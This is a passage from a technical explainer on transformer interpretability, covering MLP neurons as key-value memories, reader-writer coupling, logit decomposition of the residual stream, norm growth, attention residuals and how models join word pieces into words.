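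A write vector's effect on a token depends on its dot product with that token's output embedding. Ignoring the final normalisation and later layers, if the dot product is 0.5 and the activation is 2, the neuron adds 1 to the token's logit. This multiplies the token's probability by e, or about 2.7, before softmax rescales the total to 1. Geva and colleagues used these contributions to test whether the top token ranks first because neurons raise its logit or because they lower those of other tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2 model, the ten largest contributors in a layer added an average of 1.3 to the logit of a token as it became the model's final choice. They added an average of 0.1 to the logit of a leading token as it lost its place, so that token was mostly overtaken rather than pushed down. In the Wikipedia model, both averages were close to zero, though the largest single contributions still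 favoured the token that took first place.

They also tested whether such readings can be used to change the model's output. Strengthening ten selected write vectors in GPT-2 reduced the toxicity of its text by almost half.

### Single neurons and sparse autoencoders

If models store features in superposition, features need not have their own neurons. Many researchers therefore turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's internal vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature.

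In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary neurons with autoencoder features on SAEBench, a standard benchmark. One of its tests trains a probe on a few features and measures how accurately it detects properties such as sentiment. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored 0.876 with neurons and 0.879 with autoencoder features. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.827 and 0.846. Neurons did better on a test of whether a simple concept, such as "this word starts with S", is split across several features. Ye and colleagues also inspected features by hand and found recognisable concepts about as easily in both sets.

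However, randomly initialised models scored 0.837 and 0.798 on the probing test and did almost as well as trained neurons on the splitting test. The results may therefore be close because these two tests measure so little.

Ye and colleagues also examined transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They found that most transcoder features had no similar neuron in the original MLP, and they suspect that transcoders learn features the model does not use. But the same mismatch would appear if each of the model's real features were spread over several neurons (superposition), and matching features to single neurons cannot distinguish the two explanations.

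Interventions provide more direct evidence that some single neurons matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studies prompts that name a city and whose correct answer is the capital of its state, such as Austin for Dallas. It identifies a neuron that responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. In most of the prompts, changing this neuron's activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

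### What the weights alone reveal

The methods above need a large body of text to determine when a neuron responds. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use the weights instead in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They multiply a neuron's read or write vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary. For neurons that other researchers had already linked to a single concept, a few tokens had extreme scores and the rest were near the average. The median such neuron had a more sharply peaked score distribution than 90 percent of random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

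Most neurons mix several concepts, so their scores are less peaked. The ROTATE method searches for directions that are close to a neuron's weight vector but have more sharply peaked scores. Each time it finds one, it excludes the tokens that contributed most and searches again, up to 50 times. The resulting directions, or "vocabulary channels", are meant to separate the neuron's concepts.

To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one, then write some texts that matched the description and some that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. In two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 71 and 58 percent of the channels passed, compared with at most 49 percent for features taken from sparse autoencoders. In two layers of Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 46 and 47 percent, compared with at most 37. The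 chance rate was 17 to 25 percent. The method recovers real information without running the model on any text, but a large share of its channels fail this test. The researchers also chose these four layers for how well their vectors align with the vocabulary, which favours the method.

### Neurons that write against what they read

In the "New York" example, the new feature is perpendicular to both features the neuron reads. In real models, a neuron's write vector often overlaps with one of its read vectors. The neuron strengthens the feature it detects if the two vectors point in similar directions, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions.

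Gerstner and Schütze measured this overlap in 12 gated models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons had a write vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below -0.5 to at least one read vector. The share reached half in layers 7 to 11. Most of these neurons strengthened the direction that r_i reads when the gate was open. In all 12 models, the median overlap between r_i and the write vector was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

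Few neurons only amplify or only erase the feature they read. If a write vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with the read vector, the part that reduces the feature has a length of 0.5, and the perpendicular part, which writes something else, has a length of 0.87. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early strengthening neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream holds "Ireland", and that late weakening neurons remove information that the next-token prediction does not need. They based this on the weights and a few case studies and had not yet tested it by ablation.

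*Weakening neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, 2026) is named after the second kind, to which its subtitle attributes "outsize influence". It classifies neurons in gated models as strengthening or weakening by comparing the overlap between each neuron's own read and write vectors with the overlap between mismatched pairs, according to *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026).

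In their October 2026 study, Oh, Ahn and Yu looked mainly at ungated models and found that most of their neurons are of the weakening kind. They trained models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters and measured how each neuron's activation changes with the residual stream, averaged over many inputs. In the largest model, 83 percent of neurons wrote against the direction they responded to, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons with the strongest coupling in each layer, the share was 98.5 percent. The pattern did not form when the researchers shuffled the order of the training tokens, so word frequencies alone do not produce it.

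In another experiment, Oh and colleagues stopped training at several points, shuffled the write vectors among the neurons and resumed. Each neuron's write vector gradually turned back towards the one it had before the shuffle, while the read vectors barely moved. Training therefore fits what a neuron writes to what it reads. The exact pairing is not essential, however. After the three earliest shuffles, the model's loss recovered fully even though the write vectors only reached a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the originals.

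These results seem to conflict with Gerstner and Schütze's finding of strengthening neurons in early layers. Part of the explanation may be that gated and ungated models differ, since earlier studies of GPT-2 and OPT, which are ungated, also found suppressing neurons in early layers. The two measurements also differ. In a gated neuron, increasing the reading r_i · x by one unit changes the activation by Swish(g_i · x), which is slightly negative when the gate is nearly closed. A neuron that counts as strengthening based on its weights can therefore slightly weaken its feature on most inputs and strengthen it only when the gate opens.

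Oh and colleagues also found that interpreting write vectors as lists of promoted words works for only a minority of neurons. They counted a neuron as directly affecting the prediction if it changed the logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest. Only one neuron in twelve did, and most of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten wrote against their read direction and passed their output to later blocks, with little direct effect on the logits. It is not yet known why training produces so many of these weakening neurons.

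### How far the memory picture holds

A simple lookup would match one key and return one value. The neuron that favours "part" comes close to this, but many neurons do not.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Geva and colleagues' annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and ROTATE assumes that a neuron's weights mix concepts. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) finds the same when models process code. It identifies a set of neurons that carry each of 169 programming constructs and similar concepts, and these sets overlap heavily. The shared neurons matter to the model's predictions. For 16 constructs whose grammar fixes the next token, setting a construct's neurons to zero raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing equally many random neurons, an increase that multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by 0.67.

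Many neurons also act at once. In the Wikipedia model, 10 to 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. Geva and colleagues, who proposed the memory reading, found that in at least 68 percent of cases, the top token of the layer's total output differed from the top token of every neuron in it. A layer's output is therefore usually a blend that doesn't match any single neuron's contribution.

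*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces one such blend, in which six neurons in six layers together lead a model to predict "an" before a word that starts with a vowel. The experimenters switched off all other MLP neurons in those layers, except some that are always active, and tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the predictions moved from the intact model's. The divergence was 4.56 with none of the six neurons and 0.06 with all of them. One neuron in layer 14 reduced it to 0.68 by itself, and adding a second brought it to 0.07. Yet removing the layer-14 neuron from the full set made almost no difference because the others could replace it, so ablating neurons one at a time would have missed its role.

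Finally, many neurons respond by degrees, whereas the lookup comparison suggests that a key either matches or does not. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron near the end of OLMo-7B that acts if the word "when" is not yet among the likely next words. It raises the probability of "when" in proportion to how strongly the residual stream points to words about time, and lowers it if the stream points away from them. The MLP's response also varies continuously when a model joins word pieces into a name.

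Smooth activation functions let through small negative values that ReLU would replace with zero, and these values can carry information. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2026) found that models use them in a small group of neurons to process syntax. Removing these values from those neurons damaged grammatical performance more than a control ablation that raised overall prediction error by the same amount. The control ablation did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar.

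## How the updates add up in the residual stream

In the Colosseum example, the model's answer depends only on the residual stream vector at "of" after the last layer. Since every block only adds to the stream, a researcher can split this vector into its parts and calculate how much each update contributes to the logit for "Rome".

### Splitting a logit into direct contributions

Write e for the embedding, a_l for the attention update in layer l and m_l for the MLP update. After L layers, the vector at a position is:

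h = e + a_1 + m_1 + … + a_L + m_L

The final normalisation divides h by a number s. In RMSNorm, a common version, s is the root mean square of the vector's entries. The logit is the dot product of the result with the token's output direction u, its row in the unembedding matrix. (RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which u can absorb.) The logit therefore splits in the same way as the vector:

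logit = (u · e)/s + (u · a_1)/s + (u · m_1)/s + … + (u · a_L)/s + (u · m_L)/s

Each term is one update's direct contribution to the logit. Suppose s is 4 and the dot products with u, the output direction for "Rome", are 6 for one attention update, 9 for one MLP update and −3 for everything else combined. Dividing each by s gives direct contributions of 1.5, 2.25 and −0.75, which add up to a logit of 3. An update that raises the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" equally doesn't make either more likely relative to the other, so researchers often replace u with the difference between the two output directions.

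The updates can be split further, because an attention update is a sum over heads and source positions, and an MLP update is a sum over neurons. The embedding's own term can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which, as in a model with no layers. Elhage and colleagues found that this term often covers pairs that don't come from general grammatical rules, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

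### What direct contributions leave out

The number s depends on all the updates together. If the researcher removes the attention update from the example and s falls from 4 to 3, the logit becomes 6/3 = 2, a drop of 1, although the update's direct contribution was 1.5. An update perpendicular to every output direction contributes directly to no logit, but if it increases s, it shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident.

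The second omission is usually more serious. An update changes the input to later blocks, and so changes their updates. In the induction example, the previous-token head writes at the first "York", whereas the prediction comes from the later "New". The head's update is not in the sum at that final position, so it affects the prediction only through the induction head. Ablation measures the total effect if the later blocks recompute their outputs. To isolate the direct effect, the researcher has to hold those outputs fixed.

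Elhage and colleagues describe part of the indirect effect with "virtual weights", the product of one block's output matrix and a later block's input matrix. These weights measure how strongly the later block reads what the earlier one wrote, even if many layers separate the two. They do not capture what the later block's nonlinear function does with that input.

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects to the common description of the residual stream as linear, which researchers often cite in support of the logit lens and similar methods. Adding a vector v in one layer does not simply add v to the final vector, because every later block responds nonlinearly to the change. Even a network without residual connections has a final vector that is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last and 0 on the rest. Knowing that the final vector is a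 sum therefore does little to predict the effect of an intervention. The sum still shows exactly what each block wrote to the final vector in a particular run, which is all that direct contributions measure. Hewitt accepts that additive interventions often work, perhaps because residual connections make suitable functions easier to learn, but thinks researchers have to demonstrate this by experiment for each method.

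### Carrying the decomposition through every layer

One way to include indirect routes is to split the stream at the start and track the parts through the whole model. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do this after running the model normally and saving its attention weights, neuron activations and normalisation factors. To trace a prediction back to the input, they create one part for each input token. At first, each position contains only the part for its own token. The parts then pass through each layer as follows:

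1. Normalisation divides every part at a position by the same saved number.
2. Attention moves each part separately, using the saved weights.
3. In the MLP, each neuron keeps its saved activation, and the method divides its output among the parts. The shares come from a softmax over the dot products of the neuron's read vector with each part.

At every layer, the parts add up exactly to the model's actual residual stream, so the final logit splits into one score per input token. When the model completes "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of" with "Germany", "capital" gets the highest score, 5.27, and "Berlin" gets 3.48.

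The third step is a convention, because there is no unique way to divide a nonlinear function's output among its inputs. In the "New York" example, the neuron reads 0.88 from the part for "New" and 1 from the part for "York", so softmax assigns them 47 and 53 percent of the output, even though removing either part would eliminate all of it. Softmax also gives a share to parts that the neuron does not read. If there were ten more tokens with readings of zero, they would together receive 66 percent. The readings in a real model may differ by much more, which would reduce this problem.

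Showing that the scores are useful therefore requires experiments. Hong and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from prompts for Llama 2 13B Chat, which lowered the probability of the correct answer more than removing the tokens ranked highest by gradients or attention weights. When they kept only each method's highest-scoring tokens, all the methods performed similarly.

In another test, researchers gave models false information along with factual questions, which reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 57.5 to 10.2 percent on one dataset. They then trained a probe to detect untruthfulness and used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to its output. Masking those tokens raised accuracy to 43.1 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for an earlier method that masks the tokens where the probe detects untruthfulness. This suggests that tracing a feature to its source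 helps, because attention may have copied it from another token. However, the earlier method did better with both Qwen2 models on a second dataset.

The parts of the residual stream need not correspond to tokens. Hong and colleagues split the stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into the directions that identify a text's language and everything else. They asked the model in several languages for the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes. For the French prompt, the language part alone favoured tokens such as "né" and "de", while the rest favoured "Dutch" and "Holland".

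### Adding, strengthening and erasing features

An update can add a new feature to the stream, or strengthen or erase an existing one. A simple test is the cosine similarity between the update and the stream before the update. A positive value suggests strengthening, a negative value suggests erasing, and a value near zero suggests a new feature.

The test works well if the stream holds one feature, but it usually holds many. Suppose it consists of 100 perpendicular features, each of length 1, so its length is 10.

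| Update | Effect | Cosine similarity with the stream |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of a new feature | Adds it | 0 |
| One unit of feature A | Doubles A | 0.10 |
| Minus one unit of A | Erases A | −0.10 |
| Minus one unit of A, plus one of B | Erases A and doubles B | 0 |
| Minus one unit of A, plus one of a new feature | Replaces A | −0.07 |

Completely erasing a feature produces a cosine similarity of only −0.10 between the update and the stream, and by this measure an update that erases one feature and doubles another looks the same as one that adds something new. A value of −0.10 is still meaningful in a stream with 6,144 dimensions, where the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.013 in magnitude.

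A few unusually large entries in the stream can hide even the erasure of a feature. If one further entry always has the value 100, the update that erases A has a cosine similarity of −0.01 with the stream, no larger in magnitude than expected by chance. Such "rogue dimensions" occur in real language models and can dominate measures of similarity. A safer test is to compare the stream's dot product with a feature's direction before and after the update, though this requires knowing the direction in advance.

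Like MLP neurons, attention heads may erase features. Elhage and colleagues saw heads that attend mostly to their own position and whose output-value maps have large negative eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue means the map reverses some direction, so adding the head's output cancels part of what the stream held along that direction. These heads may erase features only in certain contexts.

An update can also weaken a feature without pointing against it. If the update is perpendicular to the stream and three quarters as long, the stream becomes 1.25 times longer. After normalisation, every feature already there is 20 percent smaller than it would have been without the update.

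### Why the stream grows with depth

This kind of overshadowing may be a common alternative to erasing. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured the stream's norm, or length, in a range of models that are now old. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5 percent per layer, so it was almost five times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5.

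We would expect adding vectors to produce some growth. If the updates were all the same length and perpendicular, the norm would rise with the square root of their number. For the norm to grow by a constant percentage, the updates have to get longer. If a layer's combined update is perpendicular to the stream, it has to be about 30 percent as long as the stream to increase the norm by 4.5 percent.

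The growth of the updates is surprising because normalisation gives each block an input of roughly constant size, so a longer stream does not by itself produce a longer update. Heimersheim and Turner therefore examined the weights. They fed random vectors of a fixed size into GPT-2 XL's MLPs and found that the outputs grew at the same rate as the real updates from layer 30 to layer 43. The attention heads' output-value maps also grew at about the rate of the attention updates. The model had thus learned larger weights in later layers. The experiment explains the growth only in part, because the random vectors activated far more neurons than real inputs do and produced longer outputs.

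Their favoured explanation is that erasing is difficult because a block receives the stream only after it has been divided by its scale, s. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and a block is set up to erase it when s is 4. The block reads 1/4, multiplies it by −4 and adds −1 to the stream, removing the feature exactly. In another text where s is 5, the block reads 1/5 and adds −0.8, leaving a fifth of the feature behind. Writing new information at a larger scale avoids this problem.

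Behaviour at the first position fits this idea. That position can attend only to itself, so with a fixed start token its vector is the same in every text, and the model can learn its scale. In GPT-2 XL, the vector's norm rose sharply and then fell in the last layers. But the norm at ordinary positions also fell in the late layers of some of the other models, so growth is not inevitable.

As the residual stream grows, early updates have less influence on later blocks. At 4.5 percent growth per layer, an update's share of the stream's length falls to about a quarter of its initial value after 30 layers. Later updates therefore have to be longer to have the same effect. Information from an early layer is still present, but a later block needs larger weights along that update's direction to get the same signal.

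### How the two blocks change effective rank

Norms and angles describe one position at a time. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, a November study, measures how the vectors at all positions in a prompt relate to one another. For each layer, Eliasof subtracts the average vector and calculates the covariance between every pair of positions. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix show how much of the variation lies along each of a set of perpendicular patterns. Let p_i be the i-th eigenvalue divided by their total. Then:

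effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

If four patterns each account for a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, it is about 2.6, and if one pattern accounts for everything, it is 1.

Eliasof applied this to 14 decoder-only models and 12 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose again. Eliasof calls the minimum a bottleneck and places it in the middle layers, though in Qwen2.5 7B it came only about 11 percent of the way through the network. In Pythia 410M, the effective rank was almost constant across layers before training.

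To separate the effects of attention and the MLP, Eliasof compared the residual stream at the bottleneck before attention, after attention and after the MLP. The comparison used 240 prompts from the PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge benchmarks, each run through both Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Update | Mean relative change in effective rank | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | +5.4% | +1.3% to +10.6% |
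| MLP | −6.6% | −12.9% to −1.7% |

Attention raised effective rank and MLPs lowered it in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Effective rank measures how evenly the differences between positions are spread over several patterns, regardless of how large those differences are. Attention can therefore raise it even though repeated averaging tends to make positions more alike. An MLP can lower it without moving any information between positions, by writing similar vectors at many positions or a very long vector at one.

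Unequal vector lengths do not seem to explain the bottleneck. When Eliasof rescaled every position's centred vector to the same length, 91 percent of prompts still had a minimum inside the network, down from almost 100 percent. The figures for attention and MLPs, however, come from covariance without this rescaling, so a few long vectors could strongly influence them. Pythia's parallel layout also complicates the comparison. Its MLP never receives the stream after the attention update, so the split depends on the choice to add that update first.

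### Designs that replace plain addition

In a standard transformer, each block reads the sum of all earlier outputs, each with a weight of 1, so it cannot read layer 3's output on its own. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) argues that this makes early information hard to retrieve, pushes later layers to produce larger outputs, and forces attention and MLP layers to read the same mixture even if different mixtures would suit them better. Several newer designs let blocks weight the earlier outputs differently.

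*Hyper-connections* keep several residual streams at each position, often four. A block reads a weighted sum of the streams and adds its output to each of them in learned proportions. A small matrix also mixes the streams at each step. If layer 3's output goes mainly to the second stream and later outputs go mainly to the others, a block in layer 30 can recover layer 3's output by giving the second stream a large weight. The block can't select that output directly, because each stream is still a running sum.

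The mixing can become unstable in a deep model. If each of 88 mixing steps enlarged the streams by 10 percent, they would grow more than 4,000-fold. DeepSeek's version, *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* (mHC), prevents this by requiring that the mixing matrix have no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns sum to 1. Products of such matrices have the same property, so mixing alone cannot make the streams grow, however many layers there are.

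*Attention residuals* give a block direct access to earlier outputs. Number the embedding 0 and the attention and MLP blocks from 1 upwards, and write v_i for the output of block i. The input to block l is:

input_l = Σ_i α_i v_i, where α = softmax of the scores w_l · Norm(v_i)

The sum runs over all outputs before block l. The vector w_l acts as a query and is fixed after training, but the v_i depend on the text, so the weights differ from token to token. This attention over depth works at a single position, alongside ordinary attention between positions.

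Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large-scale training, so the Kimi Team also tested a version that groups the blocks, uses plain addition within each group, and lets later blocks select from about eight group totals. This version reached the same loss as a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. Sebastian Raschka's guide to attention residuals puts the overhead at about 4 percent during training and 2 percent when the model is run.

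With attention residuals, the final vector is still a sum, as in the decomposition at the start of this section, but each direct contribution now has a weight that depends on the text. A block can also give an earlier output almost no weight, without any other block having to erase it. And since the weights sum to 1, a block's input can never be longer than the longest vector it combines, which removes one reason for outputs to keep growing.

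Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, combine the two ideas. They make four versions of each stored output: the original, and three that blend in the same output at up to 3, 7 or 11 preceding positions. A block chooses among depths separately for each version, then adds the four results with learned weights. They compared the designs in models with 28 billion parameters and estimated the compute advantage from four model sizes:

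| Design | What a block chooses among | Average score on 12 benchmarks | Compute advantage at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | No choice | 44.6 | 1 |
| mHC | Four running streams | 47.4 | 1.30 |
| Attention residuals | About eight group totals | 49.4 | 1.35 |
| Multi-stream attention residuals | The same totals, in four versions | 52.4 | 1.58 |

Most of the last design's advantage over ordinary attention residuals comes from blending in information from neighbouring positions. In a smaller model, the design lowered the loss from 1.867 to 1.847, but only to 1.862 without this blending. In this design, information therefore moves between positions through the residual connections as well as through attention.

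Large models already use the two simpler alternatives. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses mHC and Kimi K3 uses attention residuals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with attention residuals, in which each group covers four transformer layers.

Attention residuals also reveal which inputs each kind of block favours when it has a choice. In June 2026, Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, examined a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers on a task that requires looking up a value in a short list. The average weights at the final token were:

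| Source | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.228 |
| Older groups | 0.368 | 0.083 |
| Most recent complete group | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| Current group so far | 0.338 | 0.603 |

Attention blocks drew on a wide range of depths, while MLPs drew mostly on the current group's running total. That total includes the attention update from the same layer, so the result fits the idea that MLPs mainly work on newly gathered information.

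However, the weights are a poor guide to what the model depends on. When Javadov blocked one source at a time and rescaled the remaining weights, cutting the MLPs off from the embedding lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.4, by far the largest drop. Cutting them off from the current group lowered it by only 1.3. Almost all of the 6.4 drop came from the first third of the layers. For attention, the older groups had the largest weight, but blocking them did less harm than blocking the current group (1.9 against 2.4). The older groups mattered mainly in the last third of the layers.

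These results come from one small model that answered only 54 percent of four-choice questions correctly. Its MLPs gave the most weight to recent updates, but their strongest dependence was on the identity of the current token, early in the network.

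## Joining word pieces into words

In the "New York" example, attention brought the identity of one word to the next, and the MLP combined the two. A model has to do something similar within many single words, because tokenizers split less common words into pieces, often ones unrelated to the word's meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east. The tokenizer also splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

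Detokenization is the joining of such pieces into one representation. It can only finish at the last piece, because the causal mask prevents the position of "n" from attending to later pieces such as "astern". It is also the clearest case so far in which experiments separate attention's contribution from the MLP's.

### Evidence that models rebuild words

Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "detokenization" in 2022. According to Feucht and colleagues, Elhage's team found neurons in early layers that respond to the last token of a split word, a compound word or a famous person's name. The team also found neurons in late layers that do the reverse, helping the model write a word one token at a time. One responds to "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "straggler".

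*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched for neurons that respond to a particular compound but not to either of its words when paired with a different one. It found many individual neurons that do this almost perfectly. But common word sequences far outnumber neurons, and the paper argues that early layers represent these sequences in superposition, where each neuron responds to many unrelated sequences and overlapping combinations of neurons represent particular ones.

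Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at a position, and the tokens just before it, from the residual stream. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a split word or of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. However, the information about the pieces may still be present in directions that the probes, which were fitted to tokens of all kinds, do not detect.

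In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether models represent a whole word at its last piece. They split single-token words into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the residual stream at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. Around layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80 percent of cases.

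Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at such a word's last piece and inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64 percent of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. They conclude that the model has an inner vocabulary larger than the tokenizer's.

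Their measurements also suggested that attention and MLP layers play separate roles. The last piece of a two-piece word attended strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, but up to 90 percent less in later layers. MLP updates began to resemble the whole word a few layers before the residual stream did. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP updates that resembled the word, the share of words they could read from the stream fell from 85 to 18 percent. Removing random MLP updates had little effect.

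Some of that drop was inevitable, because they used the same similarity measure to choose which updates to remove and to score the result. Their test with country names avoids this problem. They split each name in two and asked the model for the country's capital. It answered 88 percent correctly, 74 percent after they removed random MLP updates, and 41 percent after they removed the updates that resembled the country's name.

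Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the attention step without running the model at all. GPT-2 starts each position with the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. Leaving out normalisation, the score that a first-layer head gives position j from position i is therefore a sum of six terms:

score = e_iᵀ M e_j + p_iᵀ M p_j + e_iᵀ M p_j + p_iᵀ M e_j + bᵀ e_j + bᵀ p_j

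Here M is the head's query-key map, and b comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries. The first term depends only on the two tokens. In one head, the token "iens" scores highest with "sap" and second highest with "Al", out of 50,257 tokens, which gives "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The second and sixth terms depend mainly on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. The head therefore tends to attend to nearby tokens that are likely to form a word or name with the current one. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that this explains only part of detokenization. A token that is already a whole word should not attend to its neighbour in this way, and the weights they analysed do not show what prevents it.

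### The paired-word experiment

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the two steps separately. Their main experiments take English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token, such as "poor", and split them into two, such as "po" and "or". They run the model on both versions and compute a score called canonicity, which is the cosine similarity between the stream at the last piece and the stream at the intact word, measured in the second-to-last layer.

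Canonicity predicts the model's behaviour well. For the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the model's top next token matched the one for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth. If "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology", but if it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

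Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of splits that share one piece. In each pair, the model joins one word well and the other badly. These are their examples, with canonicity in brackets:

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | 6,254 |

The words "po|or" and "err|or" end in the same piece, so the last position starts from the same vector in both runs, and any later difference there must come through attention. In "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the first piece is the same, so attention can only copy from the same earlier piece in both runs, and the difference must start with the last piece.

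The experimenters copied one block's update at the last position from the successful run into the failed run and let the model continue. For example, when they patched from "po|or" into "err|or", they measured how close the result came to "poor". They reported the share of the gap that the patch closed, where 0 percent means no change and 100 percent means as close as the successful run. They counted layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

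For pairs that share the last piece, patching the attention update of layer 1 closed 53 percent of the gap, more than patching any other single update. Patches before layer 1 had no effect. For pairs that share the first piece, the same patch closed only 1 percent, because the attention updates within each pair were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. In these pairs, patching the MLP update of layer 1 closed 53 percent.

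The attention patch closed 53 percent of the gap, raising the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful runs. With the patch, the model's top next token matched the one for the intact word in 27.6 percent of cases, up from 3.5 percent without it. The successful runs matched in 60.4 percent of cases. Attention updates taken from unrelated words closed only 8 percent of the similarity gap.

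Attention also carries information between separate words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap, compared with 50.8 percent for split words on the same measure. The layer-1 attention update therefore has about eight times as much effect when the tokens are pieces of one word.

The evidence about attention is clearer than the evidence about the MLP. When two words share only the first piece, the MLP receives "lder" in one run and "od" in the other, so its updates would differ even if it ignored "fo". In "po|or" and "err|or", which share the last piece, the MLP's inputs differ only in what attention has added, and patching the MLP update of layer 2 still closed 28 percent of the gap. The early MLPs therefore respond to both pieces. A patch from another word that ends in "lder" would show how much of the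 53 percent depends on "fo".

### What attention sends and what the MLP adds

Three of the 32 heads in layer 1 carry most of the attention signal. Patching head 27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 percent. Patching all three heads closed 39 percent, well above the 24 percent that those two results add up to, so the heads reinforce one another.

Almost all of this effect came from the value vectors at the first piece. Patching queries, keys or attention weights made hardly any difference. The heads attend to the first piece in both runs, and the outcome depends on what they copy from it.

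The three heads copy a weak signal of the whole word, not the finished word itself. Their outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. That is small, but two random directions in Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016. Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a nudge towards the right word, which the MLP then combines with the last piece.

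To test the MLP's role, they multiplied its layer-1 update at the last piece by factors from 0 to 4. With a factor of 0, canonicity in successful splits fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Canonicity rose smoothly as the factor approached 1 and declined beyond that. They found no threshold or step, and argue that this rules out a discrete lookup, in which the MLP detects a word and returns a stored vector for it.

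The conclusion does not follow from this experiment, because the experiment scales the MLP's output after the MLP has produced it. Suppose the residual stream holds a vector u, the MLP looks up a perpendicular vector v of the same length, and the intact word's vector is u + v. Multiplying v by 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 gives cosine similarities of 0.71, 0.95, 1, 0.95 and 0.86 with the intact word. The similarity rises smoothly and then falls, as in the experiment, even though the lookup was all or nothing. A better test would change the MLP's input gradually and check whether its output jumps.

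The disagreement with earlier work is also smaller than it seems. Kaplan and colleagues call their inner vocabulary "soft" because several vectors combine to form a word and a model may store the same word in more than one layer. The interpretation of MLPs as key-value memories likewise allows neurons to respond with varying strength.

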